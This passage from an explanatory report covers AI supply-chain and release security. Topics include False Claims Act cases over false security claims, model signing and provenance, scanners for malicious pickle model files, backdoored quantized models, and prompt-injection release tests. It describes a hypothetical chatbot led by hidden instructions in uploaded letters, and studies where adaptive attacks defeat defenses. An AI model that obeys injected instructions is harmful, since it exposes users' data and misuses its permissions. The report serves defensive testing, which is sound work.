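- The company knew. Deliberately avoiding the truth or recklessly disregarding it also counts, but an honest mistake does not.
- The falsehood was material, meaning that it could have affected the government's decision to pay. If an agency learned of a security gap and kept paying, the company can argue that the gap did not matter.

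A company found liable under the False Claims Act owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Settlements are usually about double the loss, according to Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* (2026).

A False Claims Act case over cybersecurity does not require a breach. Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official who oversees these cases, said in January 2026 that they are "not about data breaches" but about misrepresentations, as Akin's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms 'Significant Upward Trajectory'* (2026) reports. The government's theory is that it paid for security it did not receive. Enforcing on that basis is much better than waiting for an attack, but it makes the loss harder to calculate. In Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider*, lawyers argue that the absence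 of a breach should affect whether the government can prove damages and how large they are.

Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and typically receive between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. They filed a record 1,297 such suits on all subjects in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

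Few of the Act's cases concern cybersecurity. Jenny counted nine cybersecurity settlements in the previous year, worth $52 million, less than 1 percent of the $6.8 billion total. By Akin's count, the department had settled 15 such cases since it launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021. The pace has been uneven. National Law Review describes a June 2026 settlement as the first publicly reported in a fiscal year that began the previous October.

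Courts have rarely ruled on the government's arguments, because companies usually settle. Georgia Tech's research corporation, for example, argued that the defense cybersecurity rules did not cover its "fundamental research", but it paid $875,000 to settle before the judge decided the question.

### Four recent settlements

| Company and date | Alleged falsehood | Payment | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
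| MORSECORP, March 2025 | Reported a security score of 104 when the true score was −142 | $4.6 million | Whistleblower |
| Illumina, July 2025 | Said its gene-sequencing software met ISO and NIST security standards | $9.8 million | Whistleblower |
| LOGZONE, June 2026 | Billed the Navy without required controls; its true score was −170 | $507,144 | Government assessment |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | Billed three agencies while knowingly missing security requirements | $13 million | Whistleblower |

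The official announcements of the first three settlements mention no breach, and neither does the report on ILC.

MORSECORP made the clearest false statement, and it admitted the facts. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The original score could have been a mistake, but the 11-month delay in correcting it is much harder to excuse.

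The Illumina case is the most relevant to AI because it concerned the security of a product rather than the seller's own network. The Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* alleges that Illumina sold products to federal agencies for seven years without an adequate program for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which Illumina denied. The payment was about 2.3 times the $4.3 million the government classed as restitution. Mintz suggests this may mean the department considered the failures especially serious.

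The LOGZONE case is small, but it shows that government assessments can uncover inflated security scores. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* says Defense Contract Management Agency staff discovered the problem when they checked the company's controls. National Law Review reports that the claimed score was 280 points higher than the audited one, so the company must have claimed a score near the maximum of 110.

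The whistleblower in the ILC case was the company's former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million. The allegations covered 2018 to 2024 and included storing sensitive data with a cloud company without proper safeguards (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). ILC Dover's new owner said it had fixed the problems by October 2024, four months after buying the company, and it settled without admitting liability.

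Individuals can also face criminal charges. In December 2025, a grand jury indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor for allegedly misleading agencies about the security of a cloud platform that the Army used.

None of these cases concerns AI security, and no public settlement appears to. Such a case could still arise under existing law. If a vendor told an agency that it never trained models on the agency's prompts, and its managers knew otherwise, that would be a false statement much like MORSECORP's. *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) reports that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion in one year, so vendors have more federal money at stake.

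Vague requirements would make such a case harder to win. A prosecutor can prove that a score of 104 is wrong, but would struggle to prove that a vendor's protection for its model weights was not "appropriate".

### The secure software attestation

For a time, the US government collected signed security statements from many of its software suppliers. The policy followed the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers reached federal networks through a tampered software update. In May 2021 a presidential executive order called for secure development practices, and a 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-22-18, told agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the supplier before using certain software. CISA wrote a standard form based on practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and the government introduced it across agencies in 2024.

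The budget office withdrew the general requirement on January 23, 2026, in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. The office's director, Vought (2026), called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, ignored insecure hardware, and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own assurance policies. They may continue to use the form, and they may require suppliers to list the components in their software on request.

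Vought gave no figures for the burden. Lipner heads SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development, and writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group did not find the attestation "especially burdensome". His main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. He thinks almost any company with a mature security program would meet them all.

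This is good evidence that the form was easy for well-run companies to comply with, but it also means it changed little at those companies. Its benefit had to come from other companies, which could improve, stop selling to the government or sign a false statement. Neither Vought nor Lipner offers evidence of how many did each.

Vought is right that a single form ignores risk, since a supplier of meeting-room software signs the same statement as a supplier of software that controls a power plant. But when each agency sets its own requirements, a vendor with 12 agency customers could face 12 sets of questions. Morrison Foerster expects this "ad hoc approach" to increase uncertainty for sellers (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026). Agencies without much expertise may ask for nothing.

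The withdrawal also removed a convenient way to apply AI security guidance to many suppliers at once. NIST's profile for AI developers supplements the same framework, so the government could have added a few of its practices to the form. Now each agency would have to decide to add them itself. Companies that signed false forms can still face claims, but they may argue that the form was not material, quoting the government's own word, "unproven".

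### When breaking a promise is cheaper than keeping it

A company that cares only about money will weigh the cost of compliance against the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For example, a hypothetical supplier with a five-year contract would spend $600,000 on the required controls. If somebody proves that it billed the government without them, causing a $2 million loss, a settlement at double damages would cost $4 million and a court judgment at triple damages would cost $6 million.

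| Chance of detection | Expected cost at double damages | Expected cost at triple damages | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 | Comply |
| 20% | $800,000 | $1,200,000 | Comply |
| 12% | $480,000 | $720,000 | Comply only if the penalty is triple |
| 5% | $200,000 | $300,000 | Ignore the requirement |
| 1% | $40,000 | $60,000 | Ignore the requirement |

If the penalty is double damages, complying is cheaper only if the chance of detection is above 15 percent. Triple damages lower that threshold to 10 percent. If the chance of detection is 1 percent, complying is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds $60 million, or 30 times the government's loss.

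The chance of detection is unknown but may well be low. Nine of the 15 settlements that Akin counted involved defense requirements, and more than 100,000 companies were due to need independent CMMC assessments. If one in ten of those companies knowingly overstated its security, nine settlements would mean that about one offender in 1,000 had settled. This estimate is rough because some cases are still secret and others end without a public settlement.

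More inspections would help more than harsher penalties alone. Suppose the supplier's chance of detection is 1 percent over the five years, and government assessors then start visiting a random 2 percent of companies each year. If every visit to an offender led to a penalty, the chance would rise to about 10.5 percent. The expected cost would then be about $630,000 at triple damages, just enough to make compliance cheaper, but only $420,000 at double damages.

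The calculation leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and the damage from an actual attack, all of which strengthen the case for compliance. But penalties arrive late, which makes them a weaker deterrent. Raytheon and the company that took over its cybersecurity business settled in May 2025 over conduct that allegedly began in 2015, according to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*.

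Whistleblowers are probably the main reason detection is not even rarer. A security director knows the real score and, in this example, could receive between $600,000 and $1.2 million from a $4 million settlement. However, the Justice Department has encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more whistleblower suits, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). Defendants also argue that the Constitution does not allow private citizens to bring these suits. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that most district courts have rejected this argument, but that one federal judge in Florida accepted it and three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in it.

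### Whether liability makes companies promise and disclose less

Harsh penalties could backfire, because a company that fears a fraud case may refuse to make specific promises, tell its engineers not to record their findings, or keep quiet about weaknesses customers need to know about. This is a serious concern for voluntary AI security guidance, since a developer can avoid false statements by never claiming to follow the guidance.

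The Act punishes knowing falsehoods, not bad security. A contractor that honestly reports a score of 60 may lose the contract, but it has not lied, and the buyer is better off with an accurate 60 than a false 104. If liability leads companies to drop promises they were not keeping, the buyer loses only false assurance. Contractors also cannot escape a mandatory clause by saying less, because the government can treat their bills as implied promises to comply. The objection that liability discourages security promises is therefore much weaker for contract requirements than for voluntary guidance.

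The government also rewards companies that report their own violations. Aero Turbine, a defense contractor, and the private equity firm that controlled it did so and paid $1.75 million in 2025. The Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* acknowledges their cooperation, and Mintz estimates that they paid about 1.5 times the government's loss instead of the usual two times.

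That discount is too small to persuade a company that expects to escape detection. In the hypothetical example, confessing would definitely cost $3 million, while staying silent would cost $4 million only if somebody proved the violation. On money alone, the supplier should confess only if it puts the chance of detection above 75 percent, perhaps because an employee has already hired a lawyer. A company that discovers a problem nobody else knows about would need a much larger discount, such as paying back only the government's actual loss. Even then, it would have a financial reason to confess only if it put the chance of detection at 50 percent or higher.

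## Recording and verifying where models, data and code came from

Under AI security guidance, developers should use components from trusted sources. A pipeline can enforce this by blocking any component that lacks the right evidence, such as a signature, a build record or a clean scan. This can stop an untrusted model before anyone loads it, whereas a fraud case usually begins years after a supplier breaks its promise.

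### Model signing, step by step

An attacker who takes over a developer's web page can replace a model file and its published hash together. A digital signature is harder to fake because the attacker also needs the developer's secret key or account. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models. Maruseac (2025), who chairs the project, credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

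1. **Compute the digests.** The developer's software hashes every file in the model and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The manifest covers settings and other supporting files as well as the weights.
2. **Sign the manifest.** The developer can use its own secret key or Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an account, such as a company email address.
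3. **Publish the signature.** The developer puts it in a small separate file next to the model. Sigstore also adds an entry to a public log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* advises developers to monitor the log for signatures they did not make.
4. **Verify before loading.** The customer's pipeline recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. It also has to check who signed, because an attacker can sign files too. IBM's *signature verification* instructions, for example, tell users of its Granite models which IBM email address to expect.
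5. **Refuse the model if verification fails.** The pipeline stops if a file has changed or the wrong person signed the manifest.

The last two steps can also happen where the model runs. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that checks models in Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many computers.

Checking a model only at download would miss any changes somebody later makes to the file on the company's own server. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model when a developer uploads it to a public library, when a company chooses it for an application, and when anyone uses it to train another model.

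### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that a particular person or company signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. Like a matching hash, it does not prove that the model is safe, because a developer can unknowingly sign a poisoned model. Google's guarantee likewise assumes that nobody has compromised the computers used for training. Finding a poisoned model requires other methods, such as tests of its behavior.

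The signature may also cover a different file from the one people run. Many users of open models download a quantized version, a smaller copy that stores the weights less precisely. A third party often makes this copy, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest third party could also validly sign a copy with a hidden backdoor.

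A customer could detect this by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models in August 2026, and none recorded all the information needed to repeat the conversion reliably. They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, but the published information was enough for only one file. When they added a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched exactly on x86 processors.

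Publishers could therefore close much of this gap with little effort by recording a few more details. This is already possible for ordinary software, where independent testers can reproduce more than 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux. But an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the model during conversion, so a copy of a malicious model would still be malicious.

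### Build provenance and the SLSA levels

A signature identifies who released a file but not how they made it. Build provenance fills this gap with a record of the source code, the build service and the other inputs. The usual way to grade it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, which has these levels for builds:

| Level | What the producer must have | Main protection |
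|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing | None |
| **1** | Provenance that describes the build | Catches mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| **2** | A hosted build service that generates and signs the provenance | Reveals tampering after the build |
| **3** | A build service that also isolates each build and keeps the signing keys away from the people and code using it | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

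In the SolarWinds attack, hackers inserted their code while the company was building its software, so the company signed the tampered update and customers' signature checks passed. Level 3 is meant to make this kind of attack harder, although an attacker who controls the build service itself could still falsify the record.

A pipeline enforces provenance by comparing it with a list of expected values. For example, it could deploy a chatbot's interface only if the provenance names the company's own code repository and its approved build service. Without that comparison, an attacker could supply accurate provenance for malicious code from somewhere else.

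SLSA fits this kind of software better than it fits models. A training run is equivalent to a build, and a developer can record the hashes of the training data, the code and the finished weights. But a customer can rarely afford to repeat a training run that took weeks on thousands of chips, so it has to trust the system that produced the record. The levels also don't grade the quality of the inputs, so a developer could train a model on poisoned data and still meet every requirement of level 3.

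### Scanning model files that can run code

Some model files can run malicious code as soon as someone loads them. The best-known risk is pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding a model. Those instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found a model on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. The model had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

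Most scanners read the file without loading it and look for functions that could be dangerous. The difficulty is that harmless models use some of the same functions. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, tested scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, while Ali and Case used 252 harmless and 84 malicious ones. In this table, "missed" is the share of malicious files that the scanner passed, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless files that it flagged:

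| Scanner | Missed (Qin and colleagues) | False alarms (Qin and colleagues) | Missed (Ali and Case) | False alarms (Ali and Case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ModelScan** | 8.4% | 4.9% | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| **PickleScan** | 0% | 28.7% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| **Fickling** | 1.2% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| **ModelAudit** | Not tested | Not tested | 2.4% | 36.1% |
| **DITTO** | 0% | 0.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
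| **ModelShield** | Not tested | Not tested | 44.0% | 0% |

Qin and colleagues built DITTO, and Ali and Case built ModelShield, so independent tests of both would be valuable. DITTO uses a language model to judge whether a file's instructions are suspicious, and its accuracy depends heavily on which model it uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with one alternative model and made no mistakes with another.

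ModelShield loads the model in a controlled environment and watches what it does. Its miss rate is high partly because 23 of the 37 files it missed did nothing harmful when run, such as those that only printed a message. Nine others needed Windows or software that the test computer lacked. These nine misses reflect a real weakness of the method, because a file that does nothing on the test computer may still attack the customer's.

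The two studies are also less independent than they look, because about a third of Qin and colleagues' files came from the collection that Ali and Case used. Yet Qin and colleagues' totals imply that PickleScan raised more than 90 false alarms on those files, while Ali and Case counted 16. The teams may have treated the scanner's milder warnings differently. A company therefore has to decide which warnings will block a release before it can know how many false alarms to expect.

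Qin and colleagues also left out files that a scanner could not process, about a fifth of the total for ModelScan. A release gate should reject such files because the scan has not shown them to be clean.

False alarms matter more in practice than in these tests, because malicious models are rare. When Ali and Case ran the conventional scanners on 10,000 public models, the scanners together flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious. ModelShield detected five of those eight. If each model flagged by the conventional scanners took ten minutes to review, a company would spend about 94 hours finding the eight. Engineers with a deadline would be tempted to approve waivers without reviewing the warnings, and the gate would then block very little.

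A simpler rule is to accept only formats that cannot run code when loaded, such as safetensors, which stores the weights as plain data. This removes the need to judge whether a file's code is malicious, but the company has to convert some models or do without them. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a compromise, a loader that accepts pickle files but allows only the functions each type of model needs. In the collection that Ali and Case used, the loader blocked all 84 malicious files but also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones. Neither approach protects against poisoned weights, which can do harm without hidden code.

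### The AI bill of materials

Checks at release can't catch a problem that nobody has discovered yet. If researchers later find that a popular dataset contains poisoned examples, a company needs to know which of its systems depend on that dataset. It can look this up if it has an AI bill of materials for each system, which is a machine-readable list of the system's models, data and software.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA and its counterparts in the other six countries, published minimum elements for such a bill. They supplement the elements for ordinary software, which CISA and its partners updated in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The AI elements fall into seven clusters. This shortened example describes an imaginary chatbot that answers questions about city permits:

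| Cluster | What it describes | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Metadata** | The bill itself | Written by Permit Software Ltd.; version 1.2.0; updated November 30, 2026; signed |
| **System level properties** | The whole system and how data moves through it | PermitBot 3.1; web page, language model and index of city rules; questions stay on the city's servers |
| **Models** | Each model's identity, origin, hash, training and license | CityLM 8B, version 2; made by Example AI; SHA-256 hash 9f2c…; fine-tuned on permit questions; open weights |
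| **Datasets properties** | The source, content, sensitivity and license of the data | 12,000 help desk questions from 2023 to 2026; names removed; SHA-256 hash 41be… |
| **Infrastructure** | The software and hardware needed to run the system | Linux, Python and a model-serving library, with versions; link to a hardware list |
| **Security properties** | Controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities | Prompt injection filter; staff-only access to logs; link to security notices |
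| **Key performance indicators** | Measures of security and operation | 12 of 500 test attacks succeeded; available 99.8% of the time |

The elements of a bill of materials are voluntary, but a buyer can require the bill with each release. A pipeline can then reject a release if an entry is blank or if a model's recorded hash doesn't match the file it is about to deploy.

Checking whether the other entries are true is much harder. A supplier could write "public web data" as the source of a dataset, and the pipeline would accept it. The G7 group also tells authors to write "unknown" for a model's hash if they don't have access to the file. That is honest, but it lets a company using a model hosted by its developer complete the bill without identifying the exact model. The group decided against a separate element for a system's level of autonomy, so a bill may not show whether the permit chatbot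 can only answer questions or can also issue permits.

Even an accurate bill helps only if someone acts on it. The G7 group says a bill "by itself is not sufficient" and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security notices. Suppose a hospital has 40 AI systems and one dataset is found to be poisoned. With complete bills, the hospital could find the affected systems in minutes, but someone still has to receive the warning, run the search and have the authority to switch the systems off. A contract could therefore require the supplier to search its bills within two working days of a warning and report every affected system.

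### How common these practices are

Safer formats have spread furthest, at least among popular new models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 9.3 percent. *PickleBall*, which covered popular models of all ages in 2025, found that 21 percent were available only in pickle. The difference probably reflects older models still in use, as well as any recent improvement.

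*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that only 6.6 percent of models released with weights use safetensors, much lower than the figures for popular models. Most of the roughly two million models it covers have few downloads, but that may not explain the whole gap. The figures for popular models are a better guide to what companies are likely to install.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1 percent of 1.9 million Hugging Face models listed their training datasets, and 29.6 percent listed the model they were built from. Documentation was somewhat better for models in wider use. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The bills included a dataset for 39 percent of the models and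 a license for 73 percent, and their average completeness score was 54 out of 100.

Developers did not choose to publish these bills, so the bills measure how much information is available rather than how many developers have adopted the practice. The score could be too low, because the tool may have missed information, or too high, because it counts fields that contain nothing useful. Almost every bill had a description of the model, for example, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text. A buyer that accepts any bill with the required fields filled in may learn very little.

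The last broad count, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), found that developers signed only 0.1 percent of the changes they made to Hugging Face models in 2023, and that only 24 percent of those signatures were valid. The count predates the OpenSSF format, and some large companies have since started signing. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalog since March 2025, and OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, another public library, on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them. Automatic signing could quickly increase the share of signed models, but a signature added at upload can't reveal earlier tampering.

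The same study has some of the best evidence on voluntary and compulsory signing, although it covers ordinary software. Maven Central, a library of Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1 percent of its files had one in 2023. Docker Hub and PyPI, two large software libraries, did not require them, and the figures there were 1.0 and 0.2 percent. The libraries differ in other ways, and PyPI stopped supporting signatures in May 2023, but the gap is so large that the requirement is probably the main reason for it.

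Maven Central requires signatures, but about 27 percent of them failed verification, nearly always because of a problem with the key, such as an expired or missing one, rather than an altered file. A pipeline that refused every invalid signature would have rejected all of these files. Sigstore should reduce this problem, because developers who sign through an account have no long-term key to renew or lose.

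## Security tests and reviews that can block a release

Signatures and build records show where a component came from, but not whether the finished application is hard to attack. A chatbot can run on a properly signed model and still follow instructions that a stranger hid in a document. Companies look for such weaknesses with scanners, test attacks and human reviewers. Any of these checks can block a release, but only if someone configures the pipeline to stop when the check fails. Otherwise a scanner only produces a report, and the software is released even if nobody reads it.

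Biazotto, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating CI/CD-based Technical Debt Management in Open-source Projects*, make the same distinction for code-quality tools. A tool must run before deployment to act as a gate, because afterward it can only report. The researchers searched about 600,000 configuration files from open-source projects and found 3,684 pipelines that used at least one tool on their list. The list was incomplete and did not focus on security, so the count only roughly indicates how rare such checks are. They also describe a recurring fault in which the pipeline ignores a failed check and continues. A company with that setting could truthfully tell its customers that it checks every release, even though a failed check would not block one.

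### One change from edit to deployment

PermitBot, the imaginary chatbot that answers questions about city permits, can show how the gates fit together. A developer wants it to read the plans and letters that applicants upload, so that it can tell them what is missing. This is useful but risky, since an applicant could hide instructions for the chatbot in a letter. The developer submits the change as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can examine before it joins the main code. A plausible pipeline would then look like this:

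| Stage | Check | Rule | Who can grant a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Edit** | Search of the new code for passwords and secret keys | No secrets in the code | Nobody |
| **Pull request** | Code scanner and human review | Approval from a colleague, and from a security engineer if the chatbot can read or do something new | Head of engineering, in an emergency |
| **Build** | Scan of outside libraries for known vulnerabilities | No critical vulnerabilities | Security lead, for up to 30 days |
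| **Model check** | Hashes and signatures | Only approved model files | Nobody |
| **Security test** | 500 attempts to make the chatbot follow hidden instructions | No more than five succeed | Security lead, for up to 30 days |
| **Deployment** | Comparison of the release with the test records | The version that goes live is the version that passed | Nobody |

Two of these checks block the release. The library that opens the uploaded files has a critical vulnerability, so the developer switches to another one. Then 14 of the 500 test attacks succeed, because the chatbot can read a stranger's letter and update a permit application in the same conversation. The developer stops the chatbot from updating applications in any conversation that includes an upload, and only three attacks succeed in the next test. The change is less convenient for applicants, but the company makes it before the launch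 instead of after an incident.

The last check is needed because somebody could otherwise edit the chatbot's standing instructions after the test, and one new sentence there can invalidate the result. code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, Defense Department guidance for software teams, recommends managing prompts like code, with versions and audits, and keeping the ability to go back to an earlier model. If an outside provider hosts the model, the company should also repeat the security test on a schedule, because the provider can change the model between the company's releases.

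### Rules written as code

A pipeline can enforce a rule only if somebody writes it in a form that software can evaluate. Real policy languages vary, but part of PermitBot's rules might amount to this:

```
block if critical_vulnerabilities > 0
block if injection_tests_run < 500
block if injection_successes > 5

accept waiver if approver is security_lead
             and approver is not author
             and age_in_days <= 30
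```

The second line is easy to forget, but it matters when the test program crashes before testing starts. The program then records no successful attacks, and a pipeline with only the third line would count that as a perfect score. The last three lines give every waiver an owner and an end date. After 30 days, the pipeline blocks the next release until the team fixes the problem or the security lead signs the waiver again.

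Rules in this form apply equally to every release, including urgent ones. They also leave a history of who changed a threshold and when, which an auditor can examine. But anyone who can edit the file can raise a threshold from 5 to 50, so the company should let developers read the rules but allow only the security team to change them.

The pipeline can enforce only requirements it can measure, so someone first has to turn a vague term such as "proportionate" into a number.

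### Turning an injection test into a gate

To use a prompt injection test as a release gate, a company has to choose the attacks, define what counts as a success and set a threshold. The attacks should resemble what strangers could send, which for PermitBot means uploaded documents. A general collection of hostile chat messages would miss the new risk. The test set should also include harmless documents, since a chatbot that refuses to read anything would resist every attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defenses against prompt injection, found that the defenses that suppressed a standard attack often made the system substantially less useful.

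A security test should define a successful attack as an event that software can detect, such as a chatbot revealing one applicant's address to another. If people have to judge whether a reply looks suspicious, two testers may score the same run differently.

The threshold is partly a judgment about harm. Five successful attacks in 500 may be tolerable for a chatbot that only answers questions, but not for one that can issue permits. Some teams may prefer to require that a new version do no worse than the old one, which is a poor rule if they apply it to raw counts. In the version of PermitBot already in use, 12 of 500 test attacks succeeded. A new version with the same true success rate of 2.4 percent would exceed 12 by chance in about 42 percent of runs.

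Developers would soon learn to rerun failed tests, which makes any threshold easier to pass. A version with a true success rate of 2 percent has only about a 7 percent chance of meeting the limit of five in 500 on one run. If the team runs ten independent tests and submits the best result, the chance rises to about 49 percent. The pipeline should therefore keep the result of every run, including those that failed.

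### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the chatbot resists all n attacks in a test. If the attacks are independent and each has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest success rate that the test can't reasonably rule out. This bound is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

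If all 300 attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but a chatbot with a 1 percent rate would still pass a test of this size about 5 percent of the time. Even at 1 percent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

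| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Five successes in 500 is at PermitBot's threshold of 1 percent, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 2.1 percent.

Repeating larger tests for every release is expensive, and it may be cheaper to limit the number of tries an attacker gets. At a success rate of 1 percent per try, an attacker with five tries has about a 5 percent chance of success. The limit has to be hard to evade, however, because an attacker may be able to open another 19 accounts and get 100 tries.

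### Why adaptive attackers weaken the inference

These calculations assume that the attacker's attempts are independent and come from the same pool as the test attacks, but these assumptions may both be wrong. If the 500 test attacks are variations on ten ideas, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so the test provides much less evidence than its size suggests. An attacker can also use the chatbot's responses to revise the next attempt, which may lead to an attack unlike any in the test set, and the 3/n bound doesn't apply to such an attack.

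Several 2026 studies measured the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *AutoDojo*, a fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 0.3 percent of the time with no added defense, so any defense tested that way would have looked nearly perfect. Adaptive attacks regained a meaningful success rate against most of the defenses that had suppressed the fixed attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found, in experiments on a small open model, that defenses with low attack success rates on fixed tests had rates of up to 50 percent on adaptive ones. Frontier models are vulnerable too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust one resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 percent at the full budget.

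An adaptive test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *RAISED* (2026) describes testing a new defense with a program that learns from its successful attacks. The program received no signal to learn from, so it could not improve. *RAISED* does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A company should be equally careful about recording "no successful attacks" when the attack program had nothing to learn from.

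A fixed test set is still a good release gate for catching changes that make a system easier to attack. Major releases also need a separate adaptive test, and the result should state how much effort the attacker was allowed. A buyer can compare "no success in 150 queries per scenario" with the effort a real attacker might make. Since even the best models fail some of these tests, the company should also limit what a successful attacker can do, as PermitBot's developer did by separating uploads from the power to update applications.

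### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

AI now writes a growing share of the code that goes through these tests and reviews. The US Defense Department set out its rules for such code in DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on August 31, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). The instruction binds the department's own organizations and covers nearly all their software except research and prototypes. It applies to contractors mainly through their contracts.

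The main rules on AI-written code are:

- **Unverified input:** Teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same or similar reviews and security tests as code that people write. Developers remain "fully accountable" for it.
- **Human approval:** A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- **Records:** Each software project must record the models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test software. These records accompany the bill of materials.
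- **Outside tools:** Staff cannot enter nonpublic code or documents into a generative AI tool unless it runs on the department's systems and has approval. For tools that help write the department's proprietary software, the contract must guarantee that the supplier will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train outside models. Officials must also be able to audit how staff use the tool.

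The tools must also meet the security requirements in a guide that DoD (2025) issued the previous July.

The first rule is a sensible default, because programmers already know not to trust input from strangers. The second is harder to apply because the instruction does not define which functions are critical. A change to a file-reading library, for example, may look harmless until somebody uploads a malicious file. The instruction also requires an explicit security review of all AI-written code but a human reviewer only for critical changes, so an office could seemingly let one AI system review another's work on everything it considers noncritical.

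Under the instruction, software can run on the department's networks only if it has machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build and its security. For software that contains AI, each organization must also define performance benchmarks and verify that the system meets them before deployment. This requirement is a release gate, but each organization sets its own pass mark. Independent government staff periodically run tests to check the automated results. The security tests must also cover the pipeline itself, because an attacker who controls it could falsify a pass at every gate.

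Organizations can request an exception through an internal web portal, but the instruction contains no criteria for granting exceptions and no expiry date for them. If the portal doesn't supply these either, a temporary exception could easily become permanent.

Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* recommends that teams working with more sensitive data keep AI agents at the lowest levels of autonomy until the teams have tested their controls on that kind of data. The Army is speeding up the approval of vendors' software through Project Gatekeeper. In *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, Mitchell (2026) reports that the project went live in October 2026 and that the Army plans to add frontier AI models to its security testing.

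Teams at one Navy center reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to Leroy Mrozowski, the center's software modernization lead, in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. This is one manager's estimate, and it does not separate insecure code from code that was wrong or unnecessary.

### Whether security instructions make AI-written code safer

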